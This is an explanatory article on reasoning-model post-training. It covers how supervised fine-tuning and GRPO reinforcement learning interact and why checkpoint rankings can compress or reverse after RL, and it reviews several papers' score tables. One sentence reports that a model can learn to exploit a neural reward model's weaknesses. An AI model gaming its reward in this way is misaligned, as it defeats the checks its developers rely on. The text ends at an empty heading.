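# Why better supervised fine-tuning scores can lead to worse models after reinforcement learning

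## How do SFT and RL fit together, and what is a rank reversal?

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adapt it to the tasks they want it to do (post-training). For reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce example solutions token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own solutions, a program checks whether the answers are correct, and each update makes solutions like the successful ones more likely.

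Developers commonly run SFT several times with different data or settings, then apply RL to the model with the best benchmark score. Since late 2025, several research groups have reported that a model that leads after SFT can finish behind the others once all of them have gone through the same RL.

Much of this work follows a recipe from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the clearest documentation of how to post-train a reasoning model, and adds that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models mirror it. DeepSeek fine-tuned a pretrained model on thousands of long worked solutions, then ran RL until progress on reasoning tasks levelled off (*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It used the resulting model to generate new solutions, kept the correct ones, fine-tuned the original pretrained model again on about 800,000 samples, and finished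 with another round of RL. Real pipelines can thus alternate between SFT and RL. The experiments on ranking mostly use one round of each, SFT first, so that researchers can vary the SFT and keep everything after it fixed.

### What SFT minimises

An SFT dataset consists of prompts paired with responses. At each position in a response, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually comes next in the example. The standard loss for that token is its negative log-likelihood, −log p, and the loss for a whole response is the sum over its tokens:

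loss = −Σ log p(token t | prompt, tokens before t)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a token to which the model gave probability 0.9, 2.3 for a token at 0.1, and 4.6 for a token at 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss, so the tokens that the model was least likely to write have the strongest effect on the adjustment.

This formula doesn't measure whether the model can solve the problem. A decisive step in a proof and a filler word count equally if the model gave them the same probability, and a correct solution that uses a different method earns no credit. Researchers have proposed many other SFT objectives (loss functions for this stage) that weight tokens differently, usually to improve benchmark scores straight after SFT.

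### What GRPO does

RL replaces the example solution with a reward. The algorithm in most of the experiments on this question is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. With a simple right-or-wrong reward, one update goes like this:

1. Take a problem and sample a group of g answers from the current model. Each sampled answer is a rollout.
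2. Score each answer 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each answer's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Change the weights so that the tokens of above-average answers become more probable and the tokens of below-average answers become less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose g is 8 and two answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer outcome, whether success or failure, gets the larger advantage in magnitude. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This matters a good deal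 for models that are very confident after SFT.

GRPO keeps its updates small in two ways. First, it takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. Once that ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no extra benefit. Second, GRPO penalises the distance between the current model and a fixed reference model, which Shao and colleagues note is usually the initial SFT model. Where developers keep this penalty, the choice of SFT model determines both where RL starts and which model the penalty keeps it close to.

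GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization, which needs a separate value model, typically about as large as the model in training, to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, sampling 64 answers per question. The model's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

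That team scored answers with a learned reward model. For the reasoning stage of its later work, DeepSeek-AI relied mainly on fixed rules, such as comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against test cases. It did so because it found that a model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a neural reward model. The ranking experiments use RL with this kind of automatic check, and "RL" means this from here on unless noted otherwise.

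### Whose text the model learns from

SFT and RL differ as much in where the training text comes from as in their formulas. In RL, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which for a language model means its probabilities for the next token. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls whatever produced the SFT examples the behaviour policy, and the model in training the target policy. During RL, the target policy learns from its own rollouts.

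In their logic-puzzle experiments, for instance, Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-8B and kept roughly 100,000 with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned other models on these solutions, including the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. During SFT, the small model learns to predict each step of a solution from the larger model's earlier steps, whereas during RL it has to continue from its own earlier steps, including bad ones. The SFT dataset also stays fixed, while the RL data change with every update because the model being trained generates them.

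SFT and RL are mathematically closer than this suggests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that SFT follows the same gradient as a form of RL that rewards the model only for reproducing the example response exactly. The reward is 1 divided by the model's probability of writing that response, so less likely examples earn larger rewards. Ordinary RL doesn't have this weighting. It rewards any correct answer, but only if the model samples it, which is why the habits SFT leaves behind could matter so much for the RL that follows.

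### Scores before and after

Models are usually measured by their accuracy on a benchmark, or pass@1, which is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Because sampling is random, careful evaluations average over several attempts at each question. DeepSeek-AI typically generated between 4 and 64 responses per question, depending on the size of the test. The post-SFT score is this accuracy after SFT and before RL, and the post-RL score is the accuracy after both.

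Pass@k generalises the idea to the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. One could estimate it by drawing k answers per problem and checking whether any succeeds, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generate a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

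for each problem, then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Take five answers of which two are correct, and let k be 2. There are ten possible pairs. Three of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

Plugging the observed accuracy of 0.4 into 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives a biased estimate, 0.64, as Chen and colleagues show. Estimates made this way are too low on average because the formula in effect allows the same wrong answer to fill both places in a pair.

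Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. For example, one model might always solve half the problems in a test and never solve the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 8 the first is still at 0.5 and the second is above 0.99. In GRPO, the second model would produce a mix of right and wrong answers on nearly every problem and the first would do so on none, so they are very different starting points for RL despite their equal accuracy.

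Token entropy measures spread at a finer scale, over the possible next tokens at a single position. It is −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each token. If the model puts all its probability on one token, the entropy is 0. With four equally likely tokens it is 1.39, and with one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01 it is 0.17. Researchers usually average it over many positions in the model's output. A model with low entropy is confident but can still be wrong.

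### Three things RL can do to a ranking

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model. Suppose a developer has three SFT checkpoints, A, B and C, and runs the same RL on each, with the same problems, algorithm and number of updates. The invented scores below, in percent, show three possible outcomes.

| Checkpoint | After SFT | After RL: order preserved | After RL: rank compression | After RL: rank reversal |
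|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 66 | 60.4 | 55 |
| B | 42 | 59 | 61.0 | 58 |
| C | 34 | 51 | 60.1 | 63 |

When the order is preserved, the post-SFT score is a reliable guide to the ranking after RL. Under rank compression, RL shrinks the differences until they hardly matter. B is nominally ahead, but another run could easily undo its lead. In a rank reversal, two checkpoints change places by a clear margin, as when A falls from first to last here. This pattern matches what Zhang and colleagues found, that the advantage of a stronger SFT checkpoint can "shrink, disappear, or even reverse" after identical RL.

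In the reversal column, RL improved every model. A gained 5 points and C gained 29. In this debate, a "worse model after RL" is worse than a rival that used to trail it, but seldom worse than it was before RL. A reversal happens when the trailing model's extra gain from RL exceeds the leader's initial lead. C started 16 points behind A and gained 24 points more, so it ends 8 points ahead.

A smaller gain from RL is therefore weak evidence that SFT harmed the model that led after SFT. A model that already solves most of a benchmark has fewer problems left to solve, so we would expect its lead to shrink somewhat even if SFT did no harm. Evidence of harm must show more than a smaller gain, ideally a lower final score than the other model's.

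Spearman's rank correlation condenses such comparisons into one number between −1 and 1. Rank the m models before RL and again after it, let d be the difference between a model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for the preserved order and −1 for the full reversal. It is 0.5 for the compression column because A and B have swapped, even though all three models are less than a point apart. The measure ignores the size of the gaps, so it doesn't distinguish a swap that matters from one caused by noise.

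The rank correlation can also be high when a developer picks the wrong checkpoint. If ten checkpoints keep their order after RL except that the top two trade places, the correlation is still 0.99, but a developer who picked the leader after SFT has picked the wrong model.

### Where the assumption came from

Choosing a model by its post-SFT score assumes that a better SFT model yields a better final model. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), which tests this assumption, reports that earlier work sometimes argued for it openly but more often took it for granted. The assumption is plausible because RL begins from the weights that SFT produced, and a model that already solves more problems has more correct solutions to reinforce. Lambert, answering questions about a course based on the book, describes SFT as the foundation and RL as the way the model learns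 a lot more from there.

Published results can also seem to support the assumption without testing it. One of the papers that Kang and colleagues cite for it is *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025). In its main results, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% after SFT on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and 72.6% after RL. These scores show that RL helped this model, but not whether a different SFT model would have scored higher or lower after RL.

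Kang and colleagues give two practical reasons why the habit persists. The first is that in industry, separate teams often own SFT and RL, and each works towards its own metric, so an SFT team has done its job by that measure when it hands over the highest-scoring model. The second is that if the final model disappoints, it is hard to tell which stage was at fault. For the division between teams they cite, among other sources, Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, but the announcement describes the training recipe and doesn't discuss how Meta divides the work. Several of the researchers were at Meta, so the claim may reflect direct experience.

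The other reason, for which the evidence is firmer, is that RL takes so much time and compute. In Kang and colleagues' project, a single RL run took up to five days, each recipe was repeated at least four times, and the whole project used more than a million GPU hours. At that rate, a developer would need as much as 400 days of RL runs to compare twenty SFT candidates properly. Scoring the candidates before RL avoids those runs. According to Kang and colleagues, stopping each run early is not a dependable alternative, since the model that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

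This assumption was never universal. Kang and colleagues collect several early statements about SFT and RL that seem to contradict each other. In their summary, *DeepSeek-R1* says that an initial round of SFT is necessary for RL, while Meta's Llama 4 announcement says that too much SFT may constrain RL.

The summary overstates DeepSeek's position. DeepSeek-AI also trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with RL and no SFT, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 78.8% for the finished DeepSeek-R1. But it mixed languages, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored only 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 83.3% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-AI calls both SFT and RL "indispensable components of our training pipeline", but the reason it gives for SFT concerns tasks such as creative writing, where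 a reliable reward is hard to define. It also used the initial SFT examples to avoid an unstable early phase of RL, and it reports better performance with them than without.

The Llama 4 summary is better supported. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) warns that SFT and direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, "can over-constrain the model, restricting exploration during the online RL stage". Meta says this lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. It therefore removed more than half of its SFT data, which other Llama models had tagged as easy, and fine-tuned only lightly on the harder remainder. For its largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, it removed 95% of the SFT data.

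DeepSeek's and Meta's own accounts hardly conflict. Some SFT can make RL more stable and the model's output more readable, but a lot of SFT on easy examples can still leave a model less room to explore during RL. Neither account settles whether the better of two SFT models stays better after RL, because DeepSeek-R1 differs from DeepSeek-R1-Zero in both its initial SFT examples and its further rounds of SFT and RL, and Meta published no scores for the versions it rejected.

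## Do SFT loss functions that score better stay ahead after RL?

Zhang and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of one model on the same logic-puzzle solutions, changing only the SFT loss function. They then put each copy through the same RL run, using GRPO, and measured accuracy before and after it. In a lay summary for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, they conclude that the strongest model after SFT doesn't always become the best model after RL.

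Their tables include clear cases of a higher score after SFT followed by a worse result after RL. Taken together, though, the tables show only that the post-SFT score is a weak predictor of the final result, not that a high score is a bad sign.

### What each objective teaches

The puzzles come from SynLogic, a collection of programs that generate logic puzzles and check the answers. Newly generated puzzles are unlikely to have been in a model's pretraining data, and Zhang and colleagues removed training puzzles that overlapped with the test. They trained every copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for one pass over the same correct solutions, which were generated by Qwen3-8B.

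One way to compare the objectives is by how much each one raises a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the loss for a token with probability p is f(p), a training step raises its logit in proportion to −f′(p) × p(1−p), where f′ is the slope of the loss. For plain SFT, the loss is −log p, so the increase is proportional to 1−p. This factor is 0.99 for a token at probability 0.01 and only 0.1 for a token at 0.9.

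Most of the alternatives weaken this emphasis on unlikely tokens. One family of losses has the form (1−p^α)/α, with a push of p^α(1−p). As α approaches 0, the loss approaches −log p. At α = 1 the loss is 1−p, and the push is greatest for tokens with probability 0.5 and almost vanishes for very unlikely ones. At α = 10 the push peaks at a probability of about 0.91, so training mostly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely.

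Four more objectives use a probability cut-off q. TopP and TopLogP train only on tokens with a probability of at least q, using the losses 1−p and −log p respectively. BottomP and BottomLogP use the same two losses but train only on tokens with a probability of at most q.

TALR (token-adaptive loss reweighting) multiplies −log p by p^(1/τ), with a minimum weight of 0.01 so that no token drops out. Apart from that minimum, its gradient matches that of the (1−p^α)/α family with α = 1/τ. TALR sets τ at every step to the median loss of the examples in the batch, so it concentrates more on likely tokens when the batch is easy for the model.

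The table gives the push at three probabilities, with q = 0.2 and τ = 0.5 as illustrative values.

| Objective | Loss for one token | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | −log p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| (1−p^α)/α, α = 1 | 1−p | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| TopP | 1−p if p ≥ q, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| TopLogP | −log p if p ≥ q, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| BottomP | 1−p if p ≤ q, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
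| BottomLogP | −log p if p ≤ q, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| TALR | −log p × max(p^(1/τ), 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

BottomP ignores likely tokens and barely changes the probabilities of very unlikely ones, so it learns mainly from tokens just below the cut-off.

The last objective is −log p plus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from a reference model's. It has no row in the table because its push depends on the reference model as well as on p. A small β barely restrains the model, while at β = 1 the penalty has the same weight as the imitation loss.

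### Scores before and after GRPO

These are the pass@1 scores on held-out puzzles, in percent, for every objective except PEAR, the method Zhang and colleagues propose. They report the KL versions only for the smaller model.

| Objective | 1.7B after SFT | 1.7B after RL | 4B after SFT | 4B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 22.50 | 30.00 | 10.00 | 42.50 |
| KL, β = 0.03 | 10.00 | 42.75 | – | – |
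| KL, β = 0.3 | 5.00 | 22.50 | – | – |
| KL, β = 1 | 5.00 | 8.75 | – | – |
| (1−p^α)/α | 8.75 | 21.25 | 32.50 | 33.75 |
| TopP | 13.75 | 18.75 | 37.50 | 42.50 |
| TopLogP | 20.00 | 10.00 | 33.75 | 58.76 |
| BottomP | 3.75 | 16.25 | 32.50 | 38.75 |
| BottomLogP | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 26.25 |
| TALR | 8.75 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 36.40 |

On the smaller model, TopLogP ranked second after SFT but tied for second-last after RL. It was the only objective in the table whose accuracy fell during RL, from 20% to 10%. Light KL regularisation rose from 10% to 42.75% and finished first. BottomLogP also scored 10% after SFT but stayed there, finishing almost 33 points behind light KL regularisation.

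On the larger model, TopLogP finished first by 16 points. A developer who had seen only the smaller model's results would have rejected it. The reversal therefore depends on the model as well as the objective, so one can't call TopLogP good or bad preparation for RL in general. A stronger model may assign higher probabilities to the example tokens, so that the cut-off discards less of the data, but Zhang and colleagues don't test this. TopLogP's advantage on the larger model also depends on the measure. Its pass@8 after RL was 72.5%, barely above plain SFT's 71.25%.

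Plain SFT recovered the most on the larger model. Before RL it was tied for last at 10%, 27.5 points behind TopP, but it matched TopP at 42.5% after RL. It also overtook BottomP and the (1−p^α)/α loss, which had each led it by 22.5 points.

Spearman's rank correlation between the scores before and after RL, with tied scores sharing a rank, is 0.20 for the ten objectives on the smaller model and 0.52 for the seven on the larger. Both correlations are positive, so objectives with higher scores after SFT did not tend to score lower after RL. But the correlations are low, and with so few objectives neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. The calculation leaves out PEAR because it was designed to break the link between the two scores by aiming for a high score after RL, so it shouldn't count as evidence of how strong the link usually is.

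Choosing the objective that scored best after SFT would have meant plain SFT on the smaller model and TopP on the larger, and after RL these finished about 13 and 16 points below the best available objective. Testing on the smaller model first wouldn't have helped much either, because the correlation between the two models' final rankings is only 0.11 for the seven objectives that went through RL on both.

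### Where the text and the tables disagree

Zhang and colleagues describe the TopLogP result more strongly than their numbers allow. They write that a developer might pick TopLogP for the smaller model because it has the best scores after SFT, and that it then does worst of all after RL. In their table, however, plain SFT has the higher pass@1 before RL, at 22.5% against 20%, and TopLogP doesn't lead on the other pre-RL measures either. After RL, TopLogP and BottomLogP are tied at 10%, and the KL version with β = 1 is lower, at 8.75%. That gap is small enough to ignore, but the post-SFT ranking matters to their argument because plain SFT, the actual leader among the existing objectives, finished second after RL.

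Plain SFT's scores on the smaller model before RL also look impossible: 22.5% on pass@1, 27.5% on pass@8 and 20% on pass@128. Extra attempts can't lower the chance of success, so pass@128 can't be below pass@8 if both describe the same model, sampled the same way on the same puzzles. One of the two PEAR versions has the same problem. Either the columns come from different evaluation settings or they contain a mistake.

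Some smaller gaps make the experiment harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues list β = 0.1 among the KL settings they tried, but the results have no such row. They define one objective as (1−p^α)/α but label it (1−p)^α/α in the results tables, and they don't say which α produced the scores. Two results are also strange: plain SFT scored 22.5% on the smaller model but only 10% on the larger, and a KL penalty of only β = 0.03 cut the post-SFT score by more than half. Each objective has a single score per stage, so some of these differences may be sampling error. This might affect the exact rank of an individual objective, but the overall lack of agreement between the post-SFT and post-RL rankings doesn't depend on any one row.

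### DFT: a big lead that RL often removes

Other groups have applied RL on mathematics problems to models trained with new SFT objectives, usually while promoting a method of their own. They most often compare against DFT, from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which it treats as a constant when computing the gradient. This gives the gradient of 1−p, so DFT is the α = 1 member of the family above. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports consistent gains over plain SFT, but warns that DFT may work poorly on hard or unfamiliar examples because it gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

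The results most damaging to DFT come from *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026), which compared five objectives on two models, each followed by the same GRPO training. The objectives were plain SFT, DFT, GEM (a loss designed to keep a model's answers diverse), and two versions of the paper's own SED-SFT. SED-SFT adds a penalty of (p − ½)² to discourage extreme confidence, and its full version applies the penalty only at positions where the model rates several continuations as plausible.

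DFT ranked first of the five objectives after SFT on both models and last after RL on both. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RL raised its average over eight benchmarks from 25.4% to 31.0%, while plain SFT rose from 22.3% to 35.7%, a rank reversal with a reasonable margin. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, DFT led plain SFT by 54.2% to 43.3% before RL, but afterward all five objectives scored between 55.4% and 57.2%. This is better described as convergence, even though DFT is nominally last. DFT accounts for nearly all the reordering on Llama. The other four objectives kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.8.

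Chen, Liu and Meng don't report the two models' scores before SFT. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so DFT may have led early partly because it changed them less than plain SFT did. The win for their own method is also sensitive to the method's settings, which moved its final score on Llama between 34.2% and 37.7%.

Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, found that DFT's lead over plain SFT reversed after RL on one model and shrank on another. Their own method, PriFT, resembles DFT but takes each token's weight from a frozen copy of the model before SFT. DFT takes it from the model as it trains, so a token that becomes more likely also gains weight. They ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on models trained with plain SFT, DFT and two versions of PriFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT led plain SFT by 13.1 points before RL and trailed it by 3.0 afterwards. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT's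 lead shrank from 13.6 points to 3.0.

In the same experiment, the stronger version of PriFT had the best average accuracy on both models after SFT, and it still had the best after RL. On Qwen3-8B-Base, RL raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 47.7%, while plain SFT went from 23.2% to 42.7%. An objective can evidently raise the post-SFT score and still leave room for RL to improve the model, so a developer doesn't have to accept a weak SFT model to get a strong final one.

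### A comparison in which the ranking held

*Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared five SFT objectives on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that their ranking after SFT was almost the same after RL. The five were plain SFT, GEM, DFT, Proximal SFT, which limits how fast a token's probability can rise, and the paper's own method, CurioSFT, which trains the model partly towards a slightly less certain version of its own predictions. Each model had three passes through the SFT data and then 500 steps of GRPO.

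| Objective | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| CurioSFT | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Proximal SFT | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| GEM | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| Plain SFT | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 48.4 | 54.4 |

The loss function that scored best after SFT also scored best after RL. Only plain SFT and DFT changed places, and they had been 0.1 points apart after SFT. The rank correlation between the two stages is 0.9. The gap between first and last grew from 2.6 points after SFT to 5.0 after RL.

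The results may differ from the earlier ones because of the training examples. Wang, Gu and colleagues used solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, and plain SFT on them raised the model's average score from 21.2% to 48.5%. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of worked mathematics solutions. On a similar set of benchmarks, plain SFT raised its average only from 21.0% to 23.5%, while DFT raised it to 35.9%. They didn't run RL on that model, but they did on Qwen3-8B-Base, after plain SFT had lowered its average from 29.9% to 23.2%.

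So DFT had a large lead where plain SFT taught the model little or made it worse, and no lead where plain SFT worked well. If RL easily repairs the damage that plain SFT does, a lead that comes from avoiding this damage won't last. This would explain much of DFT's decline without assuming that DFT harmed the model. But it can't be the whole explanation, because DFT finished at least 3 points below plain SFT on two models.

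### Proximal SFT and GFT as starting points for RL

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, took the clipping rule from Proximal Policy Optimization and applied it to SFT. Let r be the probability of an example token under the current model divided by its probability under a recent copy. Training maximises

min(r, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε))

where the clip function moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. Every example token counts as a good one, so only the upper limit has an effect. With their ε of 0.28, a token that starts at probability 0.01 stops contributing once it passes 0.0128. It can rise further only after the recent copy updates, which happens every few steps. Plain SFT has no such limit and can raise the token's probability much faster.

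Proximal SFT scored about a point lower than plain SFT on the six mathematics benchmarks before RL, and about a point higher after it. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RL raised Proximal SFT from 47.0% to 53.3% and plain SFT from 48.0% to 52.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it raised Proximal SFT from 35.9% to 41.8% and plain SFT from 36.8% to 40.5%. The reversal is suggestive because it appeared on both models, but differences of about a point are weak evidence.

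On the seven benchmarks outside mathematics, Proximal SFT led both before RL (61.3% to 57.9% on the Qwen model) and after it (64.1% to 59.9%). So in this experiment, whether the post-SFT ranking held after RL depended on the benchmarks.

This experiment compared only one new method with plain SFT, so it doesn't show whether a ranking of several methods would hold after RL. Zhu and colleagues also trained a KL-regularised version and a version of Proximal SFT that began with a period of plain SFT. That second version had the highest mathematics average after SFT on both models, but the reported RL results don't include it, so we don't know whether it would have stayed ahead.

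Their largest reversal came from direct preference optimization rather than from RL with an automatic check. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended responses, preference training raised plain SFT from 17.9% to 26.5%, Proximal SFT with twice the usual training from 17.4% to 30.2%, and ordinary Proximal SFT from 11.4% to 36.4%, reversing their order. The same reversal appeared on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of open-ended responses.

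The next table gives the mathematics results for the three objectives that different research groups compared with plain SFT. Each number is the objective's lead over plain SFT in percentage points.

| Objective | Model | Source | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Chen, Liu and Meng | +10.9 | −0.6 |
| DFT | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chen, Liu and Meng | +3.2 | −4.7 |
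| DFT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Wang, Salzmann and colleagues | +13.1 | −3.0 |
| DFT | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Wang, Salzmann and colleagues | +13.6 | +3.0 |
| DFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang, Gu and colleagues | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| GEM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Chen, Liu and Meng | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| GEM | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Chen, Liu and Meng | −1.7 | −3.0 |
| GEM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang, Gu and colleagues | +0.8 | +2.5 |
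| Proximal SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Zhu and colleagues | −1.0 | +0.9 |
| Proximal SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Zhu and colleagues | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| Proximal SFT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wang, Gu and colleagues | +1.8 | +3.1 |

The sign changes after RL in six of the eleven rows. In four of those six, the lead was a point or less before RL, after RL, or both. The other two are clear reversals, and both involve DFT. GEM's sign never changed, but it was better than plain SFT in some experiments and worse in others. That is a modest result, since *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GEM and suggested that it would give RL a better start than plain SFT, which tends to make a model's answers less diverse.

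*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT more radically. Its method, Group Fine-Tuning, uses eight responses to each problem: one from the dataset, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher model and four from the model in training. It scores the responses and computes advantages within the group, as GRPO does. When a token's probability p is below a threshold, it also multiplies the token's usual contribution to the update by p, which prevents very unlikely tokens from dominating. Because GFT already uses rewards and the model's own answers, it is partly RL, and its success is weak evidence about loss functions for fixed examples.

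On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT scored better than plain SFT before RL, for instance by 70.5% to 60.7% on MATH, and it stayed ahead on the harder benchmarks after both were followed by GRPO. Plain SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO with no SFT at all. The best pipeline used SFT, then GFT, then GRPO, but it had an extra training stage. Gan and colleagues also tested DFT, Proximal SFT and another DFT-like objective, but only without subsequent RL, so we can't tell from their experiment whether RL would have changed the ranking.

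SFT loss functions that score about the same after SFT can also produce different results after RL. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) studies agents, which are models that act in several steps and read their environment's replies. It compares SFT on the agent's actions alone with SFT on both the actions and the replies. The two versions had similar benchmark scores after SFT. After the same GRPO training, the version that had learned to predict the replies finished with a higher reward on a 4-billion-parameter model. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the two versions' training rewards converged, although the version that had learned to predict the replies kept a higher token entropy.

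## Can longer training or easier examples raise the SFT score and lower the final one?

Developers can raise a post-SFT score without changing the loss function by training on the same data more times or choosing examples that the model learns more easily. Kang and colleagues tried both and then trained the resulting models with RL. Much of the extra accuracy disappeared, and in some cases the model with the higher score after SFT had the lower score after RL.

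The experiments used Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral AI's Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base. The Llama model was fine-tuned on mathematics solutions written by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, then trained with RL on the MATH training problems. The other two were fine-tuned on the SFT dataset released with *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, then trained with RL on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. The RL stage used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. Unless noted otherwise, scores are pass@1 averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, with 64 attempts at each question.

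Kang and colleagues set GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model to zero, so SFT could affect the outcome only through RL's starting weights. They also reported the best of the repeated RL runs for each recipe, which favours recipes with highly variable results. They presented the work at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, with the same main findings as in the October 2025 version.

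### More passes through the same data

An epoch is one full pass through a dataset. Repeating the data is attractive when good worked solutions are scarce, and it often raises scores measured right after SFT. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, more epochs on a small set of long solutions worked substantially better than fewer epochs on a larger set. This held for every model, benchmark and data source in the study.

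Developers who choose checkpoints by accuracy can easily train past the point where the model starts to overfit. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of agent fine-tuning, the held-out loss (the SFT loss on examples kept out of training) was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, and then rose. Accuracy kept improving for several more epochs, and the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later.

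Accuracy and held-out loss can rise together because the loss measures how much probability the model gives to the wording of the held-out examples, not whether it solves the problems. As the model gives more probability to its own way of writing, it may give less to the examples' wording and still reach the right answer.

Kang and colleagues saw the same rise in held-out loss and also evaluated the models after RL. In most of their experiments, training for two epochs on half of the examples gave better scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. Further repetition mainly helped the post-SFT score. On Mistral-NeMo-12B, that score kept rising for up to four epochs, while the post-RL score stopped rising after two. They also report that eight epochs gave a better score than two after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL.

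If the final score only levels off, the extra epochs waste compute but do no harm. The eight-epoch result is worse because the model that scored higher after SFT scored lower after RL, despite receiving four times as much SFT compute.

Kang and colleagues report some score differences for Llama3-8B on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. They compared SFT on fewer examples, with more epochs, a higher learning rate (larger updates) or both, against SFT on more varied examples without repetition. In one comparison, the model trained on repeated data scored 8.75 points higher after SFT, but they say it improved less during RL, "-1.43% vs. non-repeated". If this figure is the difference in the gain from RL, the repeated-data model still finished about 7.3 points ahead. If it is the difference in final scores, that model lost its whole lead and finished 1.43 points behind.

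Their other MATH-500 result is a clearer reversal. The model trained on varied data scored 5 points lower than the one trained on repeated data before RL and 5.94 points higher after, so it gained about 11 points more from RL. But the learning rate sometimes changed along with the number of epochs, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

Developers can find opposite advice about how long to train. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which many epochs help when SFT is the only stage, and others in which early SFT checkpoints give RL a better start. Both could be right, because the best stopping point may differ between a model that goes straight to users and one that will go through RL.

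### Short solutions and long ones

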